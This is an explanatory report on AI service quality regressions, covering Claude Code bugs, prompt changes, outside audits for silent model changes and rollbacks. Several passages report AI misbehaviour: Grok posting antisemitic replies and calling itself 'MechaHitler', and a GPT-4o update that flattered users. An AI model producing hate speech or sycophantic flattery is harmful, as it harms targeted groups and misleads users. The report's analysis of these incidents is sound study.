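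The team had tried advising users on social media and showing a tip in the program that recommended clearing old conversations. It also experimented with leaving out old tool results, messages or reasoning. Removing old reasoning worked best, so Anthropic based its 26 March change on that.

### The reasoning that kept disappearing

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can later see why it made an edit or ran a command. Anthropic intended to clear the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The cache would have expired by then, so a shorter history would make the first reply faster and cheaper. Claude Code would then go back to sending all new reasoning.

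Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request made the API keep only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the message began a new turn, and Claude also lost its reasoning for the work in progress. Claude kept its record of what it had done but gradually lost the reasons. For example, it might have left an awkward function alone because another program depended on it, then cleaned up the function an hour later. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

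Anthropic's *Context editing* helps explain why this made answers worse. By default, the API keeps the reasoning from every earlier turn for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later models, but only the last turn's reasoning for older Opus and Sonnet models. The bug left the newer models with about as much of their own reasoning as the older ones get by default, and sometimes less.

The bug also used up users' allowances faster. Each request left out reasoning that the previous one had included, so the server could reuse its cache only up to the omission and had to reprocess everything after it. Anthropic believes these cache misses caused the separate complaints about usage limits, but it gave no figures. The cost depends on how much text the server reprocesses. The table assumes that a conversation has 200,000 tokens, of which 2,000 are new, and that cached tokens cost a tenth as much as others.

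| What the server reprocesses | Tokens from cache | Tokens at full price | Cost, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new message | 198,000 | 2,000 | 21,800 |
| The last 20,000 tokens | 180,000 | 20,000 | 38,000 |
| The whole conversation | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Even a modest miss costs 1.7 times as much as a normal turn, and a complete one costs nine times as much.

Quotas also ran out quickly for reasons other than the bug. On 12 April, two days after Anthropic fixed it, *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026) linked to a new complaint on Hacker News. Cherny answered that one of the main causes the team had found was users returning to very long conversations after the cache had expired. Anthropic was considering a smaller default context window of 400,000 tokens.

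### How the bug passed every check

The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic staff. Ordinary tests rarely leave a session idle for an hour. Even a test that moved the clock forward and sent one message would probably have passed, because the system was supposed to clear the old reasoning on that message, and the fault appeared only on the next one.

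Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One, a server-side experiment run only for staff, changed how messages queue. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's thinking, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those in which staff tested the public version. Anthropic does not explain how either experiment had this effect. It also does not say how many customers' sessions the display change protected, so outsiders cannot tell how common the bug was. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

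A program could have detected this fault by raising an alarm whenever the server cleared reasoning on two messages in a row, since the API's response can report how many turns of reasoning were cleared. A fall in cache use was another clue. Anthropic's 30 April article on prompt caching describes alerts for when the share of text read from the cache falls too low, but it does not mention whether these alerts existed in March or whether the bug set them off. A fault limited to sessions that had been idle might not have lowered the overall share enough to trigger them.

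Anthropic described idle sessions as a "corner case". Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem and estimated he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Several people on Hacker News said they worked the same way. Willison is an unusually heavy user, but heavy users also send the most requests.

Some users objected to the plan as well as the error, because even if the code had worked, Anthropic would have removed part of the model's memory from their sessions without asking. One suggested that Claude Code should show how much of the allowance resuming with everything would use, and how much the user could save by dropping old reasoning. Another, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut its costs and that speed was "a convenient excuse". The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude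 Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such changes to the industry's shortage of computing power. Anthropic and its subscribers both save when a request uses fewer tokens, so we can't tell from the company's published reasons which saving mattered more to it. Claude Code can now replace a long idle conversation with a summary, which raises a similar problem, but users can turn this off.

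### A word limit that made code worse

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic says this makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten the output, the company adjusted the model's training and how Claude Code shows its thinking, and added a line to the system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail.

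Anthropic tested the line for several weeks before release and found no regression in its evaluations. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The original tests missed the damage mainly because none of them covered the kind of work that suffered. A 3% drop is also so small that a test needs many tasks to detect it. Anthropic does not name the evaluation or say how many others it ran. If it ran many, one could show a drop by chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

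Anthropic does not explain how a word limit could harm code. A plausible reason is that the text between tool calls becomes part of the input for the next step. If a model summarizes a file it has just read, it can use that summary later, but a 25-word limit leaves little room for one. Anthropic found that the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it alone might not have revealed the problem.

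### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on his social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that runs before a post reaches the bot had unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI made the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and switched the bot off about 16 hours later.

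The company then used ablations to identify three of the old instructions as responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Matching the tone of a thread full of hate speech meant writing more hate speech, though the same instruction would have looked harmless in a test with ordinary posts.

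*Groks instructies*, a page that reproduces xAI's full statement, describes the company's usual tests. xAI first tests a new model alone, then tests it connected to the bot, including how the prompt works with different kinds of X users. The company does not say whether the 7 July update went through these tests. The update did not change the model and was not meant to change the prompt, so staff may have had no reason to think it needed them.

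Another explanation is that xAI wanted some of this behaviour. PolitiFact reports that xAI edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The timing fits xAI's account better, because the worst replies came within a day after the 7 July update, but the weekend edits could have added to the effect. The three lines that xAI blamed all came from the old instructions, and xAI published no results showing whether the newer ones mattered.

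xAI had already promised in May 2025 to control such changes more tightly. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an employee had bypassed code review and changed Grok, which then made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans.

### The model switcher at the GPT-5 launch

According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, the GPT-5 router chose among four versions of the model, from the small nano to the large pro, and could turn on a thinking mode for harder questions. In a post that Willison reproduces, Sam Altman wrote on 8 August 2025 that the "autoswitcher" had been out of order for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

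Altman did not explain why the switcher broke or where messages went while it was down. His description suggests that questions that needed thinking went to a faster model. Because the rest of the service still produced answers, users experienced the outage of this one component as a regression. A fallback that sent every message to the thinking mode would have protected quality but used much more computing power. OpenAI had little spare capacity at the time, and its API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours.

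Users also could not easily tell which model had answered them. Altman promised to show this more clearly and to make it easier to ask for thinking. In the same post, he announced changes to the rule for choosing a model, so users who found GPT-5 better afterwards could not know whether the repair or the new rule had helped.

### Controls on changes outside the model

After the April incident, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Such a set would probably have caught the word limit, since a broader set did so afterwards. But more evaluations also produce more false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a drop where none exists, a harmless change will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. The company has to repeat the failed tests before trusting the results.

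Anthropic also promised to continue testing its prompts line by line. Removing a line from the full prompt shows how it behaves together with all the others, which testing it alone does not. But this method can miss lines that ask for the same thing. If each of two lines is enough to make the model too brief, removing only one changes nothing. Testing every pair would solve this, but a prompt of 100 lines has 4,950 pairs. InfoQ reports that after Anthropic had removed the word limit from Claude Code's prompt, a Reddit user found other instructions in it that told the model to be brief. The user said that a script to counter them improved the results. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it shows why removing one bad line may not be enough.

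Gating restricts a change to the model it was written for. Anthropic wrote the word limit for Opus 4.7, but it also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since added a rule to the standing instructions Claude reads when working on Claude Code, telling it to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for. Gating the word limit would have protected users of the older models, but Opus 4.7 would still have got worse.

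For any change that might reduce the quality of answers, Anthropic plans a soak period (a trial run before wide release) followed by a gradual rollout. The soak period helps catch faults that appear only under unusual conditions, such as a session left idle overnight. It helps less when nobody measures the right thing, as with the word limit, which had already gone through weeks of internal testing. A gradual rollout could have exposed fewer people to medium effort while Anthropic learned how much users disliked it.

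More of Anthropic's staff will also use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have. This removes differences such as the message-queuing experiment, which ran only inside the company. That alone would not have exposed the caching bug, because the display change hid it in public versions too. Engineers could control for this problem by turning experiments off one at a time when they try to reproduce a complaint.

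Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. When it gave its review tool the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug and Opus 4.6 did not. However, Anthropic already knew the code contained a serious bug. It also did not publish how many false warnings the tool gives on sound code, which matters because engineers soon stop paying attention to a tool that gives too many.

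xAI relied more on openness. It deleted the old instructions, tested Grok again on simulations of the threads that had set it off, and promised to publish the bot's new system prompt. Within days it used a prompt change as a repair. Willison describes how Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI reworded the prompt and posted the details on the code-sharing site GitHub. A public record lets outsiders connect a change in behaviour with a change in wording. But it works only if the published text matches what the model receives, and the July fault added instructions through other code.

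By July 2026, a named owner had to approve every change to Claude Code's system prompt, according to two team members interviewed in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). When a code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a test set for its automated reviewer, so later versions should catch the same kind of mistake. People still review changes to the core of the program, but the team now relies on automated review alone for some outer parts.

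The team had also cut the system prompt by 80%, because examples and long lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' answers worse. A shorter prompt is easier to check too, since cutting 100 lines to 20 would reduce the number of pairs of lines to test from 4,950 to 190.

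## Detecting a drop in quality and tracing its cause

Tests before release missed all three faults that made Claude worse in August and September 2025, and two of the three that hurt Claude Code in 2026, so Anthropic had to find these five faults after release. A company that changes its service all the time has to notice that answers have got worse and then work out which change caused it. On 29 August 2025, Anthropic saw complaints jump but did not at first connect them with a change it had made to its servers that day.

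### What a provider can watch after release

User ratings arrive all day and cover whatever people do with the service, but users rate only a small share of replies. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of answers got a heart. Users also cannot mark down a mistake they do not notice, such as an invented date in a fluent paragraph. In OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the ratings seemed to favour the worse model.

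Users' complaints can describe faults in detail, including ones that nobody was testing for, such as a Thai greeting in an English reply. The number of complaints is harder to interpret, because it also rises when the service gains users, or when a popular post says that the model has become worse and readers start watching for mistakes. In early August 2025, Anthropic could not distinguish the first reports of worse answers from Claude from normal variation in user feedback.

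A provider can also send test questions through the live service, so that they pass through the same router and reach the same machines as users' messages. A test sent straight to one group of servers checks those servers but skips the router. Anthropic already ran regular evaluations in 2025, and after the three faults it promised to run them continuously on its production systems to catch problems such as the routing error.

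This check can also miss small faults. If a router misdirects 0.8% of requests, about eight of 1,000 test questions go to the wrong servers. If the model normally answers 80% of the questions correctly, failing all eight lowers its score by about 0.6 percentage points, less than the 1.8 points by which two runs of a healthy model typically differ.

In a canary comparison, the provider checks the servers or users that have the change against the rest of the service over the same hours. A busy weekend or a critical news story affects both groups, so it doesn't distort the result. Anthropic released changes to small canary groups in 2025, and its engineers did spot checks, but the faults got through. The company has not published what it measured in those groups.

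A canary reveals a fault only if the fault occurs on the canary's traffic while somebody is measuring its effect. One of the Claude bugs appeared only at certain batch sizes, and the routing fault stayed small for 24 days until a different change made it worse. The Claude Code bug that kept deleting old reasoning appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, so a canary that ran for less than an hour could not have included such a session.

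### How much data a comparison needs

Statisticians usually fix two error rates before they decide how much data to collect. The significance level, often 5%, is the chance that a test reports a difference when nothing has changed. The power, often 80%, is the chance that it reports a real difference of a given size. Suppose that users mark a share p₁ of replies as bad in one group and a share p₂ in the other. Each group then needs about this many replies:

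n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the test needs about a third more replies. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fault that is half as common takes about four times as many replies.

In this example, users mark 2% of sound replies and 4% of faulty ones as bad. Those rates are invented, but the shares of faulty replies, 0.8% and 16%, match the shares of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted at first and in the worst hour.

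| Comparison | Rates compared | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Bad marks, 0.8% of replies faulty | 2% and 2.016% | 12 million replies |
| Bad marks, 16% of replies faulty | 2% and 2.32% | 32,000 replies |
| Bad marks, faulty replies against sound ones | 2% and 4% | 1,100 replies |
| Benchmark score, old version against new | 50% and 47% | 4,400 tasks |

Twelve million replies isn't many for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The bigger problem is that the rate of bad marks also changes for other reasons. If it drifts by 0.05 percentage points from one day to the next because different people are online, that is three times the effect of the fault, and collecting more replies won't remove the drift. Comparing this week with last week would therefore be unreliable, but comparing with a control group at the same time could work.

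When 0.8% of replies are faulty, they barely change the average. If the provider records which servers produced each reply, it can compare the two server groups directly. The table shows that about 1,100 replies from each group are then enough to detect the drop, and the comparison also points to the cause.

These counts are valid only if replies are independent. Under Anthropic's sticky routing they were not, because one user could give several bad marks for a single event. With sticky routing, a provider should compare conversations or users instead of replies, and it will need more data than the formula gives.

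Small differences are also hard to detect with a benchmark. Running 1,000 tasks on each version would detect a fall in the score from 50% to 47% only about 27% of the time. Giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task helps a lot. Suppose that the old version solves 8% of all tasks that the new one fails, and the new version solves 5% that the old one fails. The score still falls by three points, but about 1,100 tasks are now enough to detect it, because tasks with the same result on both versions no longer add noise.

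Frequent checks create false alarms, just as a large set of evaluations does. A provider that ran an independent test every hour at the 5% significance level would get at least one false alarm on 71% of days, even if nothing had changed. It can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then detect real faults later or miss some.

### How Anthropic traced the Claude faults of 2025

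Reports that Claude had got worse began soon after the routing fault appeared on 5 August. They persisted and became more frequent, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August.

Anthropic's benchmarks had not shown the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, though a user in a long coding session may still notice the mistake. Anthropic later said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

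Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those the user has not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but engineers often could not see the replies that people were complaining about, and it is difficult to reproduce a fault without the prompt and the reply.

Even with the prompt, an engineer could easily have failed to reproduce the routing fault. While it affected 0.8% of requests, the engineer would have had to send the prompt in about 370 new conversations for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. During the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, about 18 would have been enough. Sending more messages in the same conversation would have helped little, because they usually went to the server that had answered the first.

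The three faults also overlapped. In the last week of August, a person using Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own API could have received a reply from the wrong servers, a reply with stray foreign characters, and possibly one in which the sampling code had dropped the best token. Together, the reports therefore looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

Overlapping faults can also make a correct repair look like a failure. If three faults each cause a third of the complaints, fixing one leaves the other two thirds, and engineers may conclude that they fixed the wrong thing. On 2 September, Anthropic withdrew the configuration that caused the foreign characters, but the routing fault continued for at least two more days.

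On 29 August, a load-balancing change made the routing fault much worse, and negative reports jumped the same day. This was the clearest clue that Anthropic missed, because it considered the change standard and had no clear way to connect online reports with each of its recent releases. Engineers looking for the cause of worse answers would naturally start with changes to the model or the sampling code, and Anthropic had deployed two such changes on 25 and 26 August.

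A record of every change, with its time and the share of traffic it affected, would have identified the load-balancing change as a possible cause. But a match in time is weak evidence when a large service makes several changes on the same day. Comparing ratings by server type would have been a better test, because a routing fault should make ratings differ between the two groups of servers, while a fault in the model should affect both.

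Anthropic's public notices show how its diagnosis developed. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), a series of entries on the company's status page, described two faults that had been resolved, the routing error and a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it added that the bug had also affected Opus 3. The postmortem of 17 September added a third fault, the foreign characters, which had affected Opus 4.1 in late August.

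User reports helped Anthropic to isolate the causes of its quality problems. It said that descriptions of specific changes, examples of odd behaviour and patterns across different uses had all been useful. Anthropic first saw the dropped-token bug in Haiku 3.5. It then found complaints about Opus 3 with matching symptoms and withdrew the faulty code from that model too. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the bug there.

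The company has since developed evaluations that it says are better at telling working versions of its serving code from broken ones. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

### The search for the Claude Code faults of 2026

Anthropic had some of the same difficulties six months later, when it began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. The first reports were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the program reproduced the problems at first.

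This time, Anthropic could immediately rule out its API and inference code, which left only the harness and its settings to search. The faults were still difficult to separate because the three changes affected different users at different times. At least one of them was in effect at any time between 4 March and 20 April, except from 10 to 16 April. A user who complained repeatedly in March and April could have been noticing three different faults.

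In 2025 engineers could not reliably reproduce the faults because these occurred at random, while in 2026 two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug from them. Repeating a test many times helps to catch random faults, but not a bug that is suppressed in the tester's copy of the program.

The time each fault lasted gives a rough idea of how hard it was to find and remove.

| Fault | Began | Withdrawn or fixed | Days |
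|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude, foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude, best token dropped (Haiku 3.5) | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 or 10 |
| Claude, best token dropped (Opus 3) | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 17 or 18 |
| Claude Code, lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
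| Claude Code, old reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code, word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

For the routing fault, the table gives the date on which Anthropic began to deploy the fix.

The foreign characters were the most visible of the 2025 faults and the first to be fixed. Requests sent to the wrong server produced poor answers that looked like any others, and that fault lasted longest. The word limit lasted four days, probably because Anthropic was already investigating complaints and testing its prompt line by line. Anthropic knew about the lower effort setting from the start and spent the 34 days it lasted deciding whether users were right to dislike it.

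Anthropic credits users with the eventual diagnosis, especially those who sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific examples online that engineers could reproduce. Coding sessions suit this kind of reporting because a programmer can often supply the files, the request and the wrong result, while someone who found a chatbot's advice a little worse than last month has much less evidence to offer.

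### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

People outside the company can also try to measure whether a model has changed. The best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through its API, on tasks that included mathematics, code and medical exam questions.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. The prompt told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version left out the reasoning. It nearly always answered that the number was not prime.

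In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) distinguish what a model can do from how it behaves. Its capabilities come mainly from the first, very expensive stage of training, which companies rarely repeat, while its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which they repeat often. Some newspapers had reported that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence in the study behind those reports that GPT-4 had lost capabilities. The study showed only that its behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts, so that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

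A model's score on a prime-number test can depend on its answering habits, whatever it knows about arithmetic. A model that always answers "not prime" scores 50% when half the numbers are prime. The first version of the study by Chen and colleagues used only primes, so a model with this habit would have scored close to zero and appeared to have become much worse. The study added other numbers after the criticism.

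Their code test had a similar weakness. It counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as written, and the June version of GPT-4 had started adding formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, about 70% of the June programs worked, compared with about half of the March ones.

The change that Chen and colleagues measured still mattered, because a company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen that software fail in June, whether or not the model had kept its underlying ability. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

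The study compared two versions that OpenAI had named and dated, so it did not test whether a model can change while its name stays the same. Later researchers have concentrated on that problem.

### How outsiders detect a silent change

The obvious way to detect a drop in quality is to run the same benchmark repeatedly. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day on a shortened set of standard tasks. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

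Developers can instead compare ordinary samples of a model's text. *You've Changed* (2025) uses simple features such as the number of words in a reply or the share of words with more than six letters. It compares a feature's distribution at two times using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative curves and checks whether chance could explain it. The method needs no reference answers and can use text that a developer has already collected. But it detects only changes in style, and a model can become less accurate while its replies stay the same length.

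Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare whole replies in *Model Equality Testing*. They collect 10 replies to each of 25 prompts from the service they are checking, and the same number from a trusted source, which can be a copy of an open model or the same service at an earlier date. For each pair of replies to a prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies from the old service match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the new service also match in 12, and a reply from the old service and one from the new match in 10. The test adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third, which gives 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If the service had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the result would be close to zero. The researchers work out how large a result chance alone would produce and report a difference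 if the actual result is larger.

In their simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level for detecting changes such as storing the weights with fewer bits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. They then checked 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per check, and found that 11 gave different output from the weights Meta had published. They used a 1% level for these checks, so they would expect fewer than one false positive among the 31. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. According to the paper, he did the work as a Stanford researcher and the team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

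Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found much weaker results with the same kind of test. When smaller Llama models were stored with fewer bits, the test usually detected the change no more often than it raised false alarms. It worked better on larger models, but when only 20% of the replies came from the compressed version, it detected the change about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Anthropic's routing fault affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, so such a test would probably have missed it.

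Other methods did no better in the researchers' tests. Classifiers trained to recognise the compressed model's writing were right about half the time, the same as guessing. On a benchmark of general knowledge, the compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 77.8% and the original 78.2%. Exact comparison also failed because, even with random sampling turned off, replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies on 100 prompts. An honest provider can also fail a statistical test because it uses different serving software.

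A dishonest provider could make detection even harder by recognising common test questions and sending only those to the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires a good audit to resist such tricks, as well as to be accurate and use few queries.

### Cheaper tests that use a single token

Token probabilities give an outsider much more information than the text alone. The one-letter test by Chauvin and colleagues compares the probabilities of the first token in a reply and needs about 10 responses from each version. The researchers rate such tests by the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged copy, so guessing would get 50%. On their collection of altered models, the token-probability test got 91.5%, a set of algebra questions got 87.8%, and the test by Gao and colleagues got 67.0%.

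When the researchers used the test on real services, false alarms became the main concern. Their hourly checks added up to almost 43 years of observation across all the services, which would have produced about 19,000 false alarms at the 5% significance level. They reported a change only when the difference was both large and at least 12 standard deviations above what was usual for that service. Under this rule, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, and 34 of them were in open-weight models.

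OpenAI's services accounted for 6.9 years of that observation and showed no changes. At the average rate for all providers, they would have had about six, and the probability of finding none would be about 0.3%. This is good evidence that those OpenAI models were more stable than most, at least in the first token of a reply to a one-letter prompt.

The method works only where a provider reveals token probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to many providers, did so. Anthropic did not offer token probabilities, according to a list that Cai and colleagues compiled in March 2025.

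The same group later developed a test that doesn't need probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts at which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding can tip a near-tie either way, so repeated requests return both tokens. Such random variation makes other tests difficult, but this one relies on it, because a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie and the service then returns only one of the tokens.

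The researchers find such prompts by trial and error, sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that give different replies. They then record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check needs three replies per prompt, or 15 requests. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will return the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so checking a single prompt would often give a false alarm. The chance of this happening on all five prompts at once is about one in 1,000.

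On a collection of altered open models, this test scored 90%, while the best other text-only test scored 61% at a similar cost. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of the 131 commercial services they tried. Reasoning models were harder, because some providers hide the beginning of the model's output.

They also checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger model. It is unclear how many of the other seven were real.

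### What outside audits cannot show

The differences these audits measure may be harmless or even improvements. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on a set of programming tasks and found that distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. A new version that fixes a bug would fail the test, as would one that introduces a bug.

An audit usually cannot identify the cause, because the token-probability test gives the same signal for new weights, a changed system prompt or different hardware. When the researchers asked providers about suspected changes in mid-2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

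Intent is even harder to prove. Users often suspect that a company secretly weakens its model at busy times to save money, and Anthropic denies ever doing this. Even if an auditor proved that answers were worse at peak hours, a bug could be the cause. One of Anthropic's bugs appeared only at certain batch sizes, which change with the number of requests. Telling a bug from a deliberate attempt to save money would require the company's code and internal messages.

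Audits of an API also miss much of what ordinary people use. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model inside ChatGPT, and a check on a pinned API version would have found nothing. The Claude Code faults of 2026 didn't affect Anthropic's API either. The Claude faults of 2025 did, but they affected only a small share of replies, and without token probabilities an auditor would have had to detect them from the text alone. Checking for tied prompts might have revealed the dropped-token bug, because that method uses the token the server returns, but only if the bug occurred during one of the 15 requests.

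Better access would help outsiders detect and trace drops in quality. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the company's published safety tests. None reveals which route a request took through its servers either, so auditors cannot compare server groups, which would have helped to isolate Anthropic's routing fault.

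Special hardware could close part of this gap. Cai and colleagues tested a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can certify which program and weights it is running. It reduced the number of tokens produced per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. If users trust the chip's maker, the certificate could show them that the provider hasn't secretly substituted another model. It would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug, because the chip would have correctly certified the faulty program.

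Contracts can also discourage audits. Abraham and Bucknall report that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through broad bans on using the service to compete. One person scored the companies and a second checked the evidence, so another reader might count some of the broader bans differently. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access under a ban on competing use, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who benchmark these services in good faith for research or public oversight.

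## Deciding on a rollback and carrying it out

When a provider suspects that a change has made its answers worse, it can restore the earlier version, repair the new one, or leave the change in place while it gathers evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have done all three. The days in the table below run from the start of a release to the end of its reversal or repair. For Claude's routing fault, the count therefore ends when Amazon's customers had the fix, two weeks after Anthropic began to deploy it.

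| Change | Released | First countermeasure | Full reversal or repair | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, faulty kernels | 20 February 2024 | Repair under way within minutes of the first notice | 21 February 2024 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, flattering GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | New system prompt, 27 April | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, o4-mini snapshot | Week before 6 June 2025 | Rollback itself | Announced 6 June 2025 | Under 7 to the announcement |
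| Claude, requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Corrected routing, from 4 September | 18 September 2025 | 44 |
| Claude, foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | Withdrawal from Opus 4.1, 28 August | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude, best token dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Withdrawal from Haiku 3.5, 4 September | 12 September 2025 | 17 or 18 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 Extended thinking cut | 10 January 2026 | None announced | 4 February 2026 | 25 |
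| Claude Code, lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Startup notice and effort selector, date not published | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code, old reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | None announced | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code, word limit | 16 April 2026 | None announced | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

### What set off each reversal

The ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024 needed little deliberation, because the replies were obviously nonsense. At 23:40 UTC on 20 February (3:40 pm in San Francisco), OpenAI announced on its status page that it was investigating, and seven minutes later it reported that it had identified the problem. It was monitoring the results by 00:59 and declared ChatGPT normal at 07:14, about seven and a half hours after the first notice. The status page doesn't give a time zone, but its times appear to be in UTC, because the first notice for a later incident, which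 began at 11:39 am Pacific time on 17 June 2024, is marked 6:39 pm, the same minute in UTC.

Seven minutes is so short that OpenAI's engineers had probably started work before the notice went out. The company wrote that it had rolled out "a fix", which could mean either restoring the old kernels or correcting the new ones.

The GPT-4o update took longer to judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Sam Altman had admitted by 26 April, a day after the rollout finished, that the model "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery. OpenAI spent that weekend watching early use and user feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that by then concern had spread among users, AI experts and former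 executives, and that OpenAI engineers had acknowledged the problem. User reactions had also persuaded OpenAI to launch the update, but the reactions that led to its withdrawal came from far more people, who could describe what bothered them in words.

In its release notes for 6 June 2025, OpenAI said it was rolling back a version of o4-mini less than a week old because its automatic monitoring tools had detected more content flags, which mark text that may break its rules. The new version was only meant to improve the length of replies. A rise in flags doesn't prove that the answers were worse, since longer replies would also contain more text to flag. But this weak evidence was enough to justify the rollback because OpenAI lost little by returning to the earlier version.

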